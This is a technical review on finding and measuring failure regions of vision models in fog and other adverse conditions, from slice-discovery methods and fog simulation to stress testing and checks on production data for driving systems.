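(a × v − b × (1 − u)) ÷ (u + v − 1) = (0.246 × 0.99 − 0.075 × 0.30) ÷ 0.69 = 0.32

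Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate the accuracies by checking 60 images per attribute by hand. The correction assumes that labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's failures, but they found that this is not always true. Fog would probably violate this assumption, because CLIP is most likely to miss light fog, where the model is also less likely to be fragile.

They tested the correction on a classifier that should have recognised celebrity portraits as people. It failed on 69% of the women wearing hats, according to human labels. The estimate from CLIP's labels was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For a pedestrian detector on road scenes, the worst of the top five groups contained 14% of the pedestrians and had an error rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the worst groups.

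This approach can find only weaknesses that involve the listed attributes. If nobody lists fog, the search can't report it.

### Clustering without a list of conditions

Clustering can find conditions that nobody thought to list. For fragile images, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on each fragile image and record the output of its second-to-last layer as a list of features.
2. Cluster the images by these features. The k-means algorithm, for example, assigns each image to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.
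3. Show people or a vision-language model some images from each cluster and some from outside it, and ask what distinguishes them.
4. Apply the description to all the frames, including the robust ones, and compare the fragile shares as before.

The last step is essential because these clusters are built only from fragile images. A cluster of 60 frames of wet roads at night is weak evidence of a failure region if another 2,000 such frames are robust.

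In road scenes, the features of a whole frame may reflect the street more than a pedestrian in it. *VISLIX* (2025) therefore crops each object that a detector missed or falsely reported, with some of its surroundings, and clusters the crops. For a car detector, this produced one group of errors at an airport and another involving motorcycles.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) presented Barlow, an early method for finding failure regions without human labels. Barlow takes features from a separate network trained to resist attacks, because people find such features easier to recognise. For each class, it selects the 20 features most informative about the errors and trains a small decision tree on them to separate errors from correct answers. Each branch of the tree describes a possible failure region.

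For example, the model that Singla and colleagues examined misclassified 31% of purses, but 42% of those in which a feature resembling a buckle was weak or absent. Those purses accounted for 64% of all errors on purses. Singla and colleagues also showed 14 machine-learning practitioners Barlow's results for two classes each. All 14 could describe the important feature for at least one class, and ten could for both.

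Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, measured how well newer methods recover failure regions that are already known. Three of their datasets contain photographs in which the background or another attribute usually goes with the class, so that models fail on the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. The fourth contains pairs of handwritten digits with planted biases. For each known region, they take the discovered group that matches it best and count how many of its ten most typical images belong to the region. The table gives the average share:

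| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (faces) | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | MNIST-Sum (digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 53% | 61% | 75% | 44% |
| GEORGE | 34% | 55% | 64% | 33% |
| HiBug2 | 25% | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| k-means | 5% | 20% | 12% | 5% |
| Spotlight | 5% | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| CB-SLICE | 78–83% | 84–92% | 82–91% | 95–100% |

The first five rows are for ordinary networks. CB-SLICE works only on networks that first predict concepts, such as a bird's size, and then use these concepts to predict the class. Training such a network requires concept labels, so a team can't simply apply CB-SLICE to an existing road model.

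Domino, which clusters images by their CLIP features and the model's errors, did best on average among the methods for ordinary networks. But on Waterbirds, about half of a group's ten most typical images belonged to the known failure region, compared with only 5% of the whole group. An engineer can use the typical images to form a hypothesis, but should not treat the whole group as the failure region.

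Real searches are harder than this test because the scoring uses the known answer to pick the best-matching group, whereas an engineer has to recognise that group among the others. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that real error slices have no ground truth and that the field has no standard evaluation. Gannamaneni and colleagues compared the top groups from Domino, Spotlight and a third method with the five worst groups according to human labels, and found an overlap of only 11% to 32%. Domino's top group contained 64% of all the errors, too many to suggest one specific cause.

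Several discovered groups may also result from the same fault. After *HiBug2* repaired a model on one group, the model also improved on other groups that shared an attribute with the first.

The discovery methods above, from SliceLine to CB-SLICE, group errors rather than fragile inputs. SliceLine and Barlow's decision trees need only a yes-or-no label for each image, so an engineer can label images "fragile" instead of "wrong". This may give her more flagged images in a rare condition, because a model can be fragile on many images it classifies correctly. However, the success rates in the table may not hold for fragile inputs.

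### Do some groups lie closer to the model boundary?

A model can be equally accurate on two groups but much less robust on one of them. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) call this robustness bias in *Fairness Through Robustness*. In their illustration, a classifier gets every point right, but 70% of one group and only 30% of the other lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to change the answer.

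They measure the bias for a group at distance τ as

|share of the group farther than τ from the boundary − same share for all other images|

and count only images that the model classifies correctly. If 60% of foggy frames and 90% of the others were more than 5 brightness levels from the boundary, the bias would be 0.30. Because the result depends on τ, they also compare the groups over the whole range of distances.

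Calculating exact distances is impractical for large networks, so Nanda and colleagues use attacks to find upper bounds. They also estimate lower bounds by randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of an image. Smoothing changes the model, so the two bounds describe slightly different classifiers. For a simple model, both methods were compared with an exact calculation of which of 151 groups were more robust than the rest. Results from the attacks matched the exact calculation in 83% of cases, and those from smoothing matched in 67%.

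Nanda and colleagues found that, on a set of face photographs, every age-prediction network they tested was less robust for people labelled Black than for other people. For some age groups, the direction of the difference changed from one network to another. They conclude that the bias depends on both the data and the model.

Fog brings the classes closer together, so some of the bias measured in the fog comparison would come from the images and not from the model.

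### Verifying clusters instead of points

Verifying the area around one image gives no guarantee about similar images outside it. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) instead verify the area around a whole cluster. They run k-means with as many clusters as labels, then keep splitting any cluster that contains more than one label until every cluster has a single label. They then take the centre of each cluster and the average distance of its members from that centre, and use a verifier to check whether the network could give a different label anywhere within that distance.

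The verifier checks each wrong label separately, so a partial result can still be useful. For example, the verifier might prove that the model never predicts "empty road" within a cluster of pedestrian images, even if it sometimes predicts "cyclist".

DeepSafe worked best on a collision-avoidance network for drones, which has only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. Among the 40 densest clusters, the verifier proved 18 safe and found counterexamples in 6. In another 12, it ran out of time on some or all of the labels. But Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters using straight-line distance, while their verifier could measure distance only as the sum of the changes to the inputs. Each proof therefore covers a smaller shape inside the cluster, with about 5% of the intended volume.

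On images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each, the verifier found counterexamples in all ten clusters it checked. The clustering also left 3,029 of the 60,000 images in clusters of their own. Photographs of roads have far more pixels, so clusters based on pixel distance would probably be even less useful for them.

DeepSafe also checks the densest clusters first, because their images are the most likely to share a correct label. Rare conditions such as fog would tend to fall in sparse clusters, which DeepSafe leaves out, so it is better suited to finding regions where a model is safe than where it fails. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, suggest using the proven regions as guards while a system runs.

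### Conditions that fail only in combination

A model may work in fog and with motion blur but fail when both are present. Suppose it detects a pedestrian whenever the figure differs from the background by at least 30 brightness levels, and the difference in a clear, sharp image is 120. Fog that preserves 40% of the contrast reduces the difference to 48 levels, and motion blur can do the same by spreading a narrow figure over its surroundings. The model still detects the pedestrian in either condition. Fog and blur together reduce the difference to about 19 levels, and the model misses the pedestrian.

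Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. With three kinds of change at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, there are 216 combinations, and with four kinds there are 1,296. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) runs only the tests that involve at most two changes and predicts the results of the rest. With three kinds of change, this means running 91 tests and predicting the other 125.

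Multiplication would be enough if the changes acted independently. A model that is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of images under three separate changes would then be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. In the pedestrian example, the model passes with fog alone and with blur alone, so multiplication predicts that it will pass with both, but it fails. TestifAI therefore trains a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the results of the single and paired tests. The forest can learn from the pairs which changes make each other worse.

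On four image tasks and one language task, TestifAI predicted the results of combining three and four changes with an aggregate error below 7%, while using 60% to 80% fewer model runs than full testing. Part of the saving comes from stopping a test early once its result has settled. But when all three changes were at level 3 or above, the predicted average was off by up to 11 percentage points on one task. Arif and colleagues mention fog with motion blur as an example, but none of their experiments included fog; the image changes they tested included motion blur, contrast, brightness and zoom.

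TestifAI scores each combination over a whole dataset, so it identifies dangerous conditions rather than fragile images. An engineer who wants to know which scenes fail under fog and blur still has to measure neighbour accuracy with both applied. A person should also check that the images are still recognisable, since several changes together can hide a pedestrian completely.

Some failures appear only when three changes coincide, so tests that combine two changes at a time miss them. Suppose the original contrast is 120 levels, and fog, blur and low light each preserve 60% of it. Any two together leave 43 levels, and the model passes every paired test, but all three leave 26 and it fails. Arif and colleagues found that adding a modest number of three-way tests to the training data improved the predictions, and they recommend adding them when engineers suspect a three-way interaction.

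## Can the analysis find fog failures before deployment?

Because foggy images are scarce, engineers often add artificial fog to clear ones and find the density at which the model fails on each. This exposes many weaknesses before deployment, but there is only limited evidence that models fail in the same way in real fog.

Artificial fog also leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a dataset of simulated driving scenes, points out that in real fog the light and traffic change too, and that there is usually no fog-free image of the same scene.

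### How to add fog to an image

Fog scatters away some of the light that travels from an object to the camera, and it scatters daylight into the camera's view. The standard equation, known as Koschmieder's law, adds the two effects for each pixel:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

- I is the pixel's brightness in fog.
- J is its brightness in the clear image.
- A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog itself. Engineers often estimate it from the sky.
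- d is the distance in metres from the camera to whatever the pixel shows.
- β is the scattering coefficient, which sets how quickly the fog removes light with distance.
- t is the transmission, the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

β is hard to picture, so engineers usually start from visibility, the distance V at which an object keeps only a small share of its contrast. With a threshold of 5%, exp(−βV) = 0.05, which gives β = 3.0 ÷ V. A visibility of 100 m therefore means a β of about 0.03, and an object 50 m away keeps exp(−0.03 × 50), or about 22%, of its contrast.

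Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 60, the wall behind it 180 and the fog 200. At 50 m in this fog, the coat's brightness becomes 169 and the wall's 196. The difference between them shrinks from 120 levels to 27. The table shows how much contrast remains at other distances:

| Visibility | β | Object at 25 m | Object at 50 m | Object at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.003 | 93% | 86% | 74% |
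| 200 m | 0.015 | 69% | 47% | 22% |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 22% | 5% | 0.3% |

Values of β from different studies are not always comparable. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) adds fog to road images from the Waymo dataset and calls a β of 0.03 "light fog". If its distances are in metres, that is a visibility of only 100 m. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses values from 0.05 to 0.14 on images of drones. But it replaces the true distance with a formula that makes the fog thickest at the centre of the image, so its β does not correspond to any particular visibility.

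### From clear frames to a failure curve

With the fog equation, an engineer can measure failure severity, the lowest fog level at which the model fails, for every frame:

1. Collect clear, labelled validation frames, including pedestrians at several distances.
2. Run the model on them. Any frame it already gets wrong has a failure severity of 0.
3. Estimate the distance at every pixel with lidar, stereo cameras or a network that infers depth from a single image. Treat the sky as infinitely far away.
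4. Choose visibility levels that cover the operational design domain and go somewhat beyond it, such as ten levels from 1,000 m down to 25 m. Convert each to β.
5. Render every frame at every level, changing only β.
6. Run the model on all the versions. Record the first level at which it fails, and whether it recovers in thicker fog.
7. Have people look at the version on which the model first failed, to rule out frames in which the fog has hidden the pedestrian.
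8. For each level, plot the share of frames on which the model has not yet failed.

Suppose that, out of 500 frames, the model has failed on 20 by the time visibility drops to 200 m, on 150 by 100 m and on 425 by 50 m. The share of frames on which it still works falls from 96% to 70% to 15%. If the vehicle may drive in visibility down to 200 m, the 20 early failures occur in conditions it is allowed to drive in, and the engineer should inspect those frames first.

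The visibility at which a model fails is hard to compare between frames because it depends on the pedestrian's distance. The model from the earlier example needs a difference of 30 levels to detect a pedestrian who differs from the background by 120 on a clear day. It fails when t drops below 0.25, which means that βd exceeds 1.39 or, equivalently, that visibility is less than about 2.2 times the pedestrian's distance. The model therefore misses a pedestrian at 100 m once visibility falls to 216 m, but detects one at 20 m until visibility falls to 43 m. The first frame looks much more fragile, although the model needs the same contrast in both. Recording βd at the point of failure removes the effect of distance. A frame on which the model fails at a βd of 0.5 would then stand out as unusual, however far away the pedestrian is.

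Testing at only one fog level can miss most of a detector's decline in performance. Levy Birkental and colleagues tested a drone detector at ten levels, and its average detection score was 96% lower in the thickest fog than in clear air. Most of the loss came in light to moderate fog. In one example frame, the detector found the drone at the two lightest levels and missed it at the other eight.

### Four detectors in artificial bad weather

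Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, measured failure severity for four object detectors. They used 100 images, of which 60 came from dashboard cameras and 40 from the COCO collection. Software added fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightening or darkening to each image, at strengths from 0% to 100% in steps of 2.5%. Their name for failure severity is the first failure coefficient:

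first failure coefficient of x = the smallest strength i at which M(φ(x, i)) differs from M(x)

Here M(x) is the detector's output on the clear image and φ(x, i) is the image with the effect at strength i. Two outputs differ if the object's class changes or if the boxes around it no longer overlap by more than a set amount. Pettersen and Zhu average the coefficients over all the images:

| Detector | Average in fog | Standard deviation in fog | Average over all seven conditions |
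|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 70.0% | 18.4 points | 71.9% |
| YOLOv11s | 61.1% | 27.5 points | 43.5% |
| YOLOv5s | 59.0% | 26.1 points | 43.0% |
| Detectron2 | 54.2% | 25.1 points | 39.6% |

Faster R-CNN was the most robust detector in every condition. With 100 images, each fog average has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the gap between the two YOLO versions may be due to chance.

Fog was one of the milder conditions. In snow, the other three detectors failed at average strengths below 20%. But the snow effect itself may partly explain these failures, because every detector's confidence dropped sharply at the first 2.5% of snow and then rose again as the snow got heavier. In fog, confidence fell gradually, as expected.

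Pettersen and Zhu suggest that it is dangerous to rely on Faster R-CNN when fog strength is above 70%. That limit is too high, because 70% is the average strength at which the detector fails. If the coefficients roughly follow a bell curve, the detector fails on half of the images by 70%, and on about 5% of them by 40%. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that a safe limit may also have to take the standard deviation into account. An engineer can set a limit more easily from the curve over the dataset, by reading off the strength at which 1% or 5% of frames have failed.

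Their definition of failure can also make a detector look better than it is. Like prediction stability, it uses no labels, so consistent mistakes count as robust. It also considers only the object that the detector recognises best. If fog hides a distant pedestrian at 20% strength but a large car nearby stays visible until 80%, the frame scores 80%. Recording a separate failure severity for every labelled pedestrian would be better for safety testing.

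The fog strengths have no known relation to visibility. Pettersen and Zhu say that someone would have to calibrate them against measured visibility before using them to set a limit for real driving. The computation is light enough to run on a desktop computer, where their experiments took less than 11 hours.

### Does training on artificial weather help?

Pettersen and Zhu then compared four versions of a detector that a university racing team uses to find the cones along a track. The first version had no training in bad weather, and its average first failure coefficient over the seven conditions was 83.9%. The team trained the second version on artificial examples of all seven conditions and on extra images of orange cones, and it reached 89.6%. Two later versions had more training, including real images of bad weather, but did slightly worse than the second.

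The gains were also uneven. The second version improved from 65% to 92.5% in sun flare, and all three retrained versions withstood every level of brightening. Scores in rain and darkness rose by only 2 to 5 points. In snow, scores fell from 72.4% without retraining to 69.7% for the best retrained version. Fog results varied with no clear pattern.

Pettersen and Zhu interpret these results as diminishing returns and possibly as forgetting, in which a network loses an ability while learning something else. The evidence for forgetting is weak, because they tested one series of models on 100 images and the declines were small. The extra cone images may also explain some of the second version's gain. Still, the results suggest that tests after retraining should include weather the retraining did not target.

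Levy Birkental and colleagues got a clearer benefit from training specifically on fog. Their fog-trained detector scored up to 0.32 higher than the original in fog, out of a maximum of 1, but still failed in the thickest fog. In clear skies, it scored 9.1% lower than the original. They made the training fog and the test fog the same way, so the result doesn't show how much the detector would improve in real fog.

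Training on a mixture of fog densities seems to work better than training on a single one. *FogDrive* reports this for detectors in simulated scenes. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, found that detectors trained on 75% of the images with mixed densities did about as well as detectors trained on all of the images with one density.

### Which driving frames are fragile in rain and fog?

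For their steering tests, Zhong and colleagues used frames from three tracks in a driving simulator. They added rain to half of the altered versions of each frame and fog to the other half. They set the tolerance for a correct steering angle at three times the model's mean squared error on unaltered frames, so a more accurate model was held to a stricter standard.

For a model called Epoch, 45.8% of correctly handled frames were fragile, but this figure combines rain and fog. A frame's neighbour accuracy falls below 0.75 if the model handles every rainy version but fails on slightly more than half of the foggy ones, or if it handles every foggy version but fails on slightly more than half of the rainy ones. To find fog failures, an engineer would have to calculate neighbour accuracy for the foggy versions alone.

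Zhong and colleagues also trained a detector to recognise fragile frames without making altered versions of them. They first labelled each training frame as fragile or robust by testing its altered versions. A small network then learned to predict the label from the output of the steering model's second-to-last layer. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged frames that are fragile) and recall (the share of fragile frames that the detector flags). The precision and recall figures below follow from their counts:

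| Steering model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 when flagging at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 80% | 78% | 78.9% | 58.6% |
| DAVE-2 | 68% | 45% | 54.1% | 19.3% |
| Chauffeur | 50% | 36% | 41.7% | 14.6% |

The best result, 78.9%, is high largely because fragile frames were common. About 59% of test frames were fragile for Epoch, so even random flagging scored well. Fragile frames were rarer for the other two models, and the detector missed more than half of them. The detector is useful for choosing which frames to inspect first, but an engineer can't assume that unflagged frames are safe.

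### Haze, contrast and blur on single images

*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) measures how much haze, contrast change and blur a network can withstand on each image. It makes haze with the fog equation but uses the same transmission t at every pixel, and defines the strength of the haze as ε = 1 − t. A uniform t suits a close-up of a road sign, because the whole sign is at about the same distance. For each image, DeepCert repeatedly halves the range of possible ε values until it has located, to within 0.002, a point where the network's answer switches from right to wrong.

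Paterson and colleagues tested six networks on German speed-limit signs. The network that did best on clear images had 98.8% accuracy, but in heavy haze it did worse than a network that had scored 98.4% on clear images. Another network was fairly robust to haze but did badly when the contrast changed. They suggest that a vehicle with a haze sensor could switch between networks as conditions change.

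One type of sign seemed almost immune to haze because both of the best networks assigned a completely blank, haze-coloured image to that class. Similarly, a road model that outputs "empty road" for any all-grey image will appear very robust on empty roads, so the engineer should also measure its failure severity on frames that contain pedestrians.

DeepCert can also use a formal verifier to check every haze level up to a limit. On the 30 traffic signs that Paterson and colleagues checked, the verifier gave the same values as ordinary testing. But on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck, the halving search used in testing put the first failure at an ε of 0.365, while the verifier found one at 0.072. The network called the truck a car in light haze, classified it correctly again at 0.18, and then called it a bird in thicker haze. Pettersen and Zhu's search in steps of 0.025 would have caught the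 earlier failure, since the network was still wrong at 0.1.

### Can small pixel changes stand in for fog?

Robustness to small pixel changes is the most widely studied kind, so it would be convenient if it predicted robustness to fog. Paterson and colleagues measured both on the same images. The table gives their results for six signs and two simple networks, with the pixel radius in brightness levels out of 255:

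| Sign image | Network 1A: pixel radius | Network 1A: haze at failure | Network 1B: pixel radius | Network 1B: haze at failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| 114 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 47 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 52 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 2.6 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.76 | 2.6 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 2.6 | 0.76 | 2.6 | 0.81 |

The pixel radius does not reliably predict which network tolerates more haze. On images 4 and 52, network 1B has the larger radius but fails in thinner haze. On image 114, the radii are equal, but network 1A withstands twice as much haze.

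Within a single network, the two measures agree better. For network 1B, the average haze at failure rises from 0.23 at the smallest radius to 0.64 at the middle one and 0.73 at the largest. Paterson and colleagues selected these six images from a larger set, so the pattern may not be typical. If it is typical, an engineer who already has pixel radii could use them to decide which images to test in fog first.

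The two measures can differ because fog changes pixels by far more than these radii. White haze with an ε of 0.45 brightens a black pixel by about 115 levels. The largest radius in the table is 2.6 levels, so a proof at that radius doesn't cover the hazy image.

Making a network more robust to small pixel changes can make it less accurate in fog. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to fool it. Yin and colleagues found that this training raised a CIFAR-10 network's average accuracy over 15 kinds of image damage from 77% to 81%, but lowered its accuracy in fog from 90% to 73%. Accuracy on clear images also fell, from 96% to 87%, so part of the drop in fog could reflect a general loss of accuracy.

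*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) largely ruled out that explanation by using much weaker attacks. The network's accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points on clear images, and its average accuracy on damaged images rose from 74.6% to 83.4%. Its accuracy in fog still fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Accuracy in fog fell further as the training attacks got stronger, reaching 54.1% with the strongest. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also found that ordinary adversarial training can greatly reduce robustness to image damage, especially fog and low contrast.

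Yin and colleagues explain the loss in terms of spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness varies across an image. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark, and fog mostly alters the broad patterns. In support of this, a network given only the fine detail of ImageNet photographs scored 65% in fog, compared with 57% for an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, however, a similar network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, and training on fog-like noise didn't help either, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

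This loss of accuracy in fog is avoidable. Kireev and colleagues also tested AdvProp, a form of adversarial training that normalises attacked and ordinary images separately inside the network. It scored 88.2% in fog, almost the same as ordinary training, and still raised average accuracy on damaged images to 82.9%. Yin and colleagues got 95% in fog with AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mix of image changes, without attacks. A team can therefore pursue both kinds of robustness but has to test them separately.

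### Does artificial fog predict failures in real fog?

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that do well on synthetic corruptions also do well in real adverse conditions. They used segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, trained on clear street scenes from Cityscapes. They scored each model on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and on real images of fog, rain, snow and night from ACDC.

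Averaged over all types of damage, the artificial scores predicted the real ones well, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, so scores in artificial fog account for about 12% of the variation between models in real fog. The artificial frost effect, which overlays a picture of frost, predicted scores in real fog better, with a correlation of 0.68.

These correlations concern the ranking of models, so they don't show whether a given model fails on the same images in both kinds of fog. They also apply to only one fog effect at one strength. ImageNet-C covers the picture with a random cloudy pattern regardless of distance, so a nearby car and a distant one can lose the same amount of contrast. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts simplified effects like this with simulations that use depth, scene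 geometry and lighting. Fog from the full equation may predict real results better, but Agnihotri and colleagues did not test it.

Mohamed and Huang's Clear2Fog tool produces more realistic fog. It estimates the distance at every pixel from the image itself, because methods that rely on lidar often leave areas beyond the lidar's range free of fog. It also keeps the fog a neutral colour, where older methods can add a blue or green tint. In 440 comparisons, people preferred its images to those of an established method 93% of the time. This preference doesn't guarantee that a model will react to the images as it does to real fog. A realistic appearance may not be necessary either, since Agnihotri and colleagues' artificial snow looks quite unlike real snow but predicted the real scores well.

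Mohamed and Huang tested whether their artificial fog was useful in practice by training detectors on it first and then on real foggy images. With the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network, the detectors did worse than ones trained only on real fog, because they still relied on patterns learned from the artificial images. A learning rate ten times higher reduced this problem, and the best detector then scored 0.0117 higher than with real images alone, out of a maximum of 1. Such a small gain suggests that artificial fog can supplement real foggy images but can't replace them.

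Images of real fog are still scarce. Mohamed and Huang describe Seeing Through Fog, one of the few datasets recorded in real fog, as limited in scale. But even a small set could help validate the artificial test. ACDC, for example, pairs foggy photographs with clear ones. An engineer could add artificial fog to the clear photograph until its visibility matches that of the foggy one, run the model on both foggy images, and count how often it fails on the same fixed objects, such as signs and kerbs.

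### What the fog equation leaves out

With a single β, the equation produces uniform fog, but real fog is often patchy, so some simulators vary β randomly. The equation also uses one value for atmospheric light, which is reasonable in daylight but not at night, when headlights and street lamps create bright halos.

Real fog affects the camera in ways that artificial fog usually does not. Droplets can settle on the lens and blur part of the view. The camera also adjusts its exposure to the foggy scene, then sharpens and compresses the picture, whereas engineers usually add artificial fog after those steps. They can test some of these effects by adding other changes along with the fog, such as blur.

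Streets also usually have fewer vehicles and pedestrians in fog, as Mohamed and Huang note. Adding fog to a clear frame of a busy street may therefore produce a scene that rarely occurs, and failure rates on such frames do not estimate failure rates on the road.

Many vehicles also carry lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Fog weakens each pulse on the way out and on the way back, so an object returns t² of the light that it would return in clear air. In visibility of 100 m, that is about 5% for an object 50 m away. The fog also reflects part of the pulse, which can create a false object in front of the car. Clear2Fog calculates the reflections from the object and the fog using the same β as the camera image, and keeps the stronger one. If an engineer adds fog to the camera images but leaves the lidar data clear, a model that combines them can use the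 lidar to find objects that it would miss in real fog.

Fog has little effect on radar. *FogDrive* provides matching camera, lidar and radar data, and found that adding radar to a camera and lidar detector improved it at every fog density. It also tested removing fog from images before detection, but training the detector directly on foggy images worked better. Standard measures of image quality did not predict how well the detector would detect objects.

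### Searching for the likeliest failure

The fog tests above treat each frame separately. But a car that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect the same person a tenth of a second later and stop in time. Adaptive stress testing examines the whole system over time. Engineers developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems and later applied it to self-driving cars.

The method runs the vehicle's software in a simulator. At each time step k, a search algorithm chooses a disturbance aₖ, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading. A probability model, which the engineers have to supply, gives the chance of each disturbance in the current situation sₖ. Among all the sequences that end in a failure such as a collision, the algorithm looks for the one with the largest value of

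log p(a₁ | s₁) + log p(a₂ | s₂) + … + log p(aₙ | sₙ)

This sum is the logarithm of the sequence's probability, so the failure with the largest sum is the most likely one. The algorithm is usually a form of reinforcement learning, which tries many sequences and concentrates on the more promising ones.

Suppose the car hits a pedestrian in two simulated sequences. In one, the fog is very dense (probability 0.001) and the pedestrian crosses normally (0.5), so the sequence has a probability of 0.0005. In the other, the fog is light (0.05) and the pedestrian stops and then steps out suddenly (0.04), so the sequence has a probability of 0.002. Adaptive stress testing would favour the collision in light fog because it is four times as likely. A test that only thickens the fog on still frames would not find this collision, since the pedestrian's movement is part of the cause.

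Adaptive stress testing doesn't measure how robust the model is on each frame, so it can't produce a failure curve or show which images have a weakness in common. It also doesn't estimate the total probability of failure, because many sequences less likely than the one it finds may also end in a collision. Its results depend on the probabilities engineers choose, and a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. An engineer can combine the two methods by using the failure curve to find the visibility at which the model starts to miss pedestrians, then running adaptive stress testing around that visibility to see which misses lead to a collision.

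## How can inputs from production be checked?

After deployment, a vehicle drives through real fog, and the images it records have no labels. The telemetry may contain millions of frames, but people can inspect only a few, so engineers have to choose those frames well and be careful when generalizing from them to the rest.

### From one flagged image to a group

Suppose a delivery vehicle flags a frame because its safety driver braked hard while the model's answer was "empty road". The engineer can check the frame in five steps:

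1. Record what triggered the flag, the model version, the time and place, and a few seconds of video. Other possible triggers are a disagreement between camera and radar, or an answer that changes from one frame to the next.
2. Compute prediction stability, which needs no label. If 21 of 50 altered versions get the same answer as the original, it is 0.42.
3. Find where this value falls in the validation profile. If 240 of 10,000 validation frames have a stability of 0.42 or less, the frame is at percentile 2.4.
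4. Ask people to inspect and label the frame without telling them the model's answer. The label and the answers from step 2 then give the neighbour accuracy, with no further model runs.
5. Search all the stored frames, flagged or not, for similar ones, and measure their stability too.

The percentile is meaningful only if the engineer measured the validation frames with the same model version, the same kinds of change and the same number of altered versions. Computing the percentile within one condition also helps. If 60 of the 300 foggy validation frames have a stability of 0.42 or less, the flagged frame is at percentile 20 among foggy frames. The frame is then unusual for the whole dataset but fairly ordinary for fog, so it probably reflects a weakness that the engineer already knows about.

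Adding artificial fog to a frame that already shows real fog would spoil the comparison. When visibility is 100 m, a pedestrian 50 m away has 22% of the contrast they would have in clear weather. Adding the same amount of artificial fog leaves 22% of that, or about 5%. Small changes in brightness and position don't have this problem.

A high percentile doesn't mean the model's prediction is correct, because frames with wrong but robust predictions also rank at the top of the profile. When the trigger suggests a mistake, as hard braking does, people should review the frame regardless of its stability.

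For the search in step 5, the engineer can compare images by the features of a separate, general-purpose vision network, because the driving model's own features may not represent a pedestrian that the model missed. If 70 of the 200 most similar frames (35%) have a stability below 0.75, compared with 8% of frames overall, they may belong to a failure region, which she would then have to confirm on new drives.

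### Why flagged images need a random sample beside them

Flagged images are a biased sample because the flagging rules select frames where an error seems likely. Suppose the fleet records 100,000 frames in a week and the model gets 1,000 of them wrong. The rules flag 300 of these errors and 400 frames that the model got right. The error rate is 43% among flagged frames but only 1% among all frames. The engineer never sees the other 700 errors, which may differ in kind from the flagged ones. They could include pedestrians whom neither the model nor the driver noticed.

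The flagged set is also a biased sample of driving conditions. If 2,000 of the week's frames show fog and the rules flag 200 of them, fog accounts for 2% of the driving but 29% of the 700 flags. The number of flags can also change even if the model stays the same. If the company tells its drivers to brake earlier in fog, the rules will flag more foggy frames.

To correct for this, the engineer needs a random sample of the frames that no rule flagged. If she labels 1,000 of the 99,300 unflagged frames and finds 7 errors, she can estimate the total:

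300 + 99,300 × (7 ÷ 1,000) = 995 errors

The estimate is close to the true figure of 1,000, but it is based on only 7 errors, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 600 to 1,700. It still shows that the flagging rules probably miss more than half of the errors, which could not be learned from flagged frames alone.

The vehicle has to choose the random frames without regard to their content, for example by saving one at a random moment in every ten minutes of driving. It should also store them until it can send them. If it discards frames when it has no mobile signal, a foggy valley with poor reception will be missing from the sample.

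### Has the robustness profile shifted?

The engineer can use a random sample of production images to test whether the robustness profile has changed since validation. The sample has to be random because images flagged for unstable predictions will show a heavy lower tail even if nothing has changed. She also has to use prediction stability for both profiles because the production images have no labels.

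The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two cumulative curves by the largest vertical gap between them:

D = the maximum over s of |F_production(s) − F_validation(s)|

where F(s) is the share of images with a stability of at most s. If the profiles are really the same, D exceeds the following limit in about 5% of tests:

1.36 × √(1 ÷ validation images + 1 ÷ production images)

With 10,000 validation frames and 1,000 production frames, the limit is 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

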